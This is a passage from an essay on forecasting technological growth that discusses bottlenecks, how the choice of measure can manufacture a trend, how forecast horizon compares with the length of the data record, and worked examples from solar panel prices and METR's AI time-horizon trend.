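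The usual reply is that new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray writes that the information industry had kept doubling for 100 years by inventing ways around each barrier. The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues supports him, since growth in its computing series does not slow from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that a new S-curve replaces each old one. Modis answers that the curve enclosing all the small S-curves must itself level off, which is probably true eventually, but his argument doesn't establish when.

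Successive technologies can keep one part growing fast, but in the model with two parts in sequence they don't speed up the slow part. In Gray's own field, for example, hardware doubled every 18 months while the scientific literature on computing doubled only every five years. For the whole process to double every six months, engineers would have to speed up all 20 steps twice a year. Artificial general intelligence might make this possible by supplying the effort for every step. METR tentatively judged that AI research at Anthropic had no serious bottleneck ahead, but that judgment covered only one company and one year.

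Sharov and Gordon also thought that computing was no longer a bottleneck. In 2013 they wrote that it had become a cheap commodity and would bring less revolutionary progress than in the previous three decades. This forecast has failed, since AI companies now compete for computing power. Their general argument still holds, because investment did move to the new bottleneck, but predicting which industry will be the bottleneck ten years ahead is evidently hard.

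### What makes an extrapolation more trustworthy

A forecaster who can choose the measure after seeing the data can often find a steady trend, so a long, smooth curve is much less impressive if the measure was chosen to produce one. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports that one measure of small arms has grown faster than exponentially for about 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. But the study derived both the formula for this measure and the growth curve from the historical data. The kinetic energy of the projectiles, a more obvious measure, shows no such trend.

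Even when the unit of measurement stays fixed, the thing it counts can change. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets became much better as their cost fell, so cost per set understates the progress.

Knowing the mechanism behind growth can improve a long forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five imprecise early measurements. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The improvement is less convincing than it looks, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Knowing the mechanism helps more in an epidemic. If each infected person would at first infect R₀ others, and people mix at random, the population reaches herd immunity when 1 − 1/R₀ of it has been infected, or two thirds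 if R₀ is 3. For computing, the known physical limits are too distant to help much in forecasting the next ten years.

A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind growth can also watch that mechanism for signs that the trend is changing. Birth rates, for example, showed that the world population curve was failing long before its forecast date.

A growth forecast is more reliable when its horizon is short compared with the length of the data record. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors in the estimated trend begin to dominate when the horizon exceeds that length. Epoch AI's current trend for training compute begins in 2020, so by this rule it supports forecasts to about 2032. Sixty years of transistor counts would support a longer forecast, but only if the process behind them stays much the same.

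Extrapolation is a particular problem for Potapov's forecast because it predicts a new level of control. If Turchin's theory is right, the growth rate should change with that transition, so even a very long record from before it may be of little use. Heylighen, who expects such a transition, writes in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) that he has little confidence in quantitative extrapolation because the change will be so fast and radical.

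Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar panel prices in advance, with a range. From a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and an average fall of about 10 percent a year, they calculated a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their trend gives about 27 cents for 2024, with a 95 percent range of very roughly 6 cents to $1.30. Wholesale panels sold for around 10 cents that year, so the central forecast was nearly three times too high, but the price was within the range.

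METR's first trend did worse over a much shorter period. Its seven-month doubling time implied a leading time horizon of less than three hours by February 2026, well below the low end of METR's range for that month. Some of the gap may be due to the change of tasks in the meantime.
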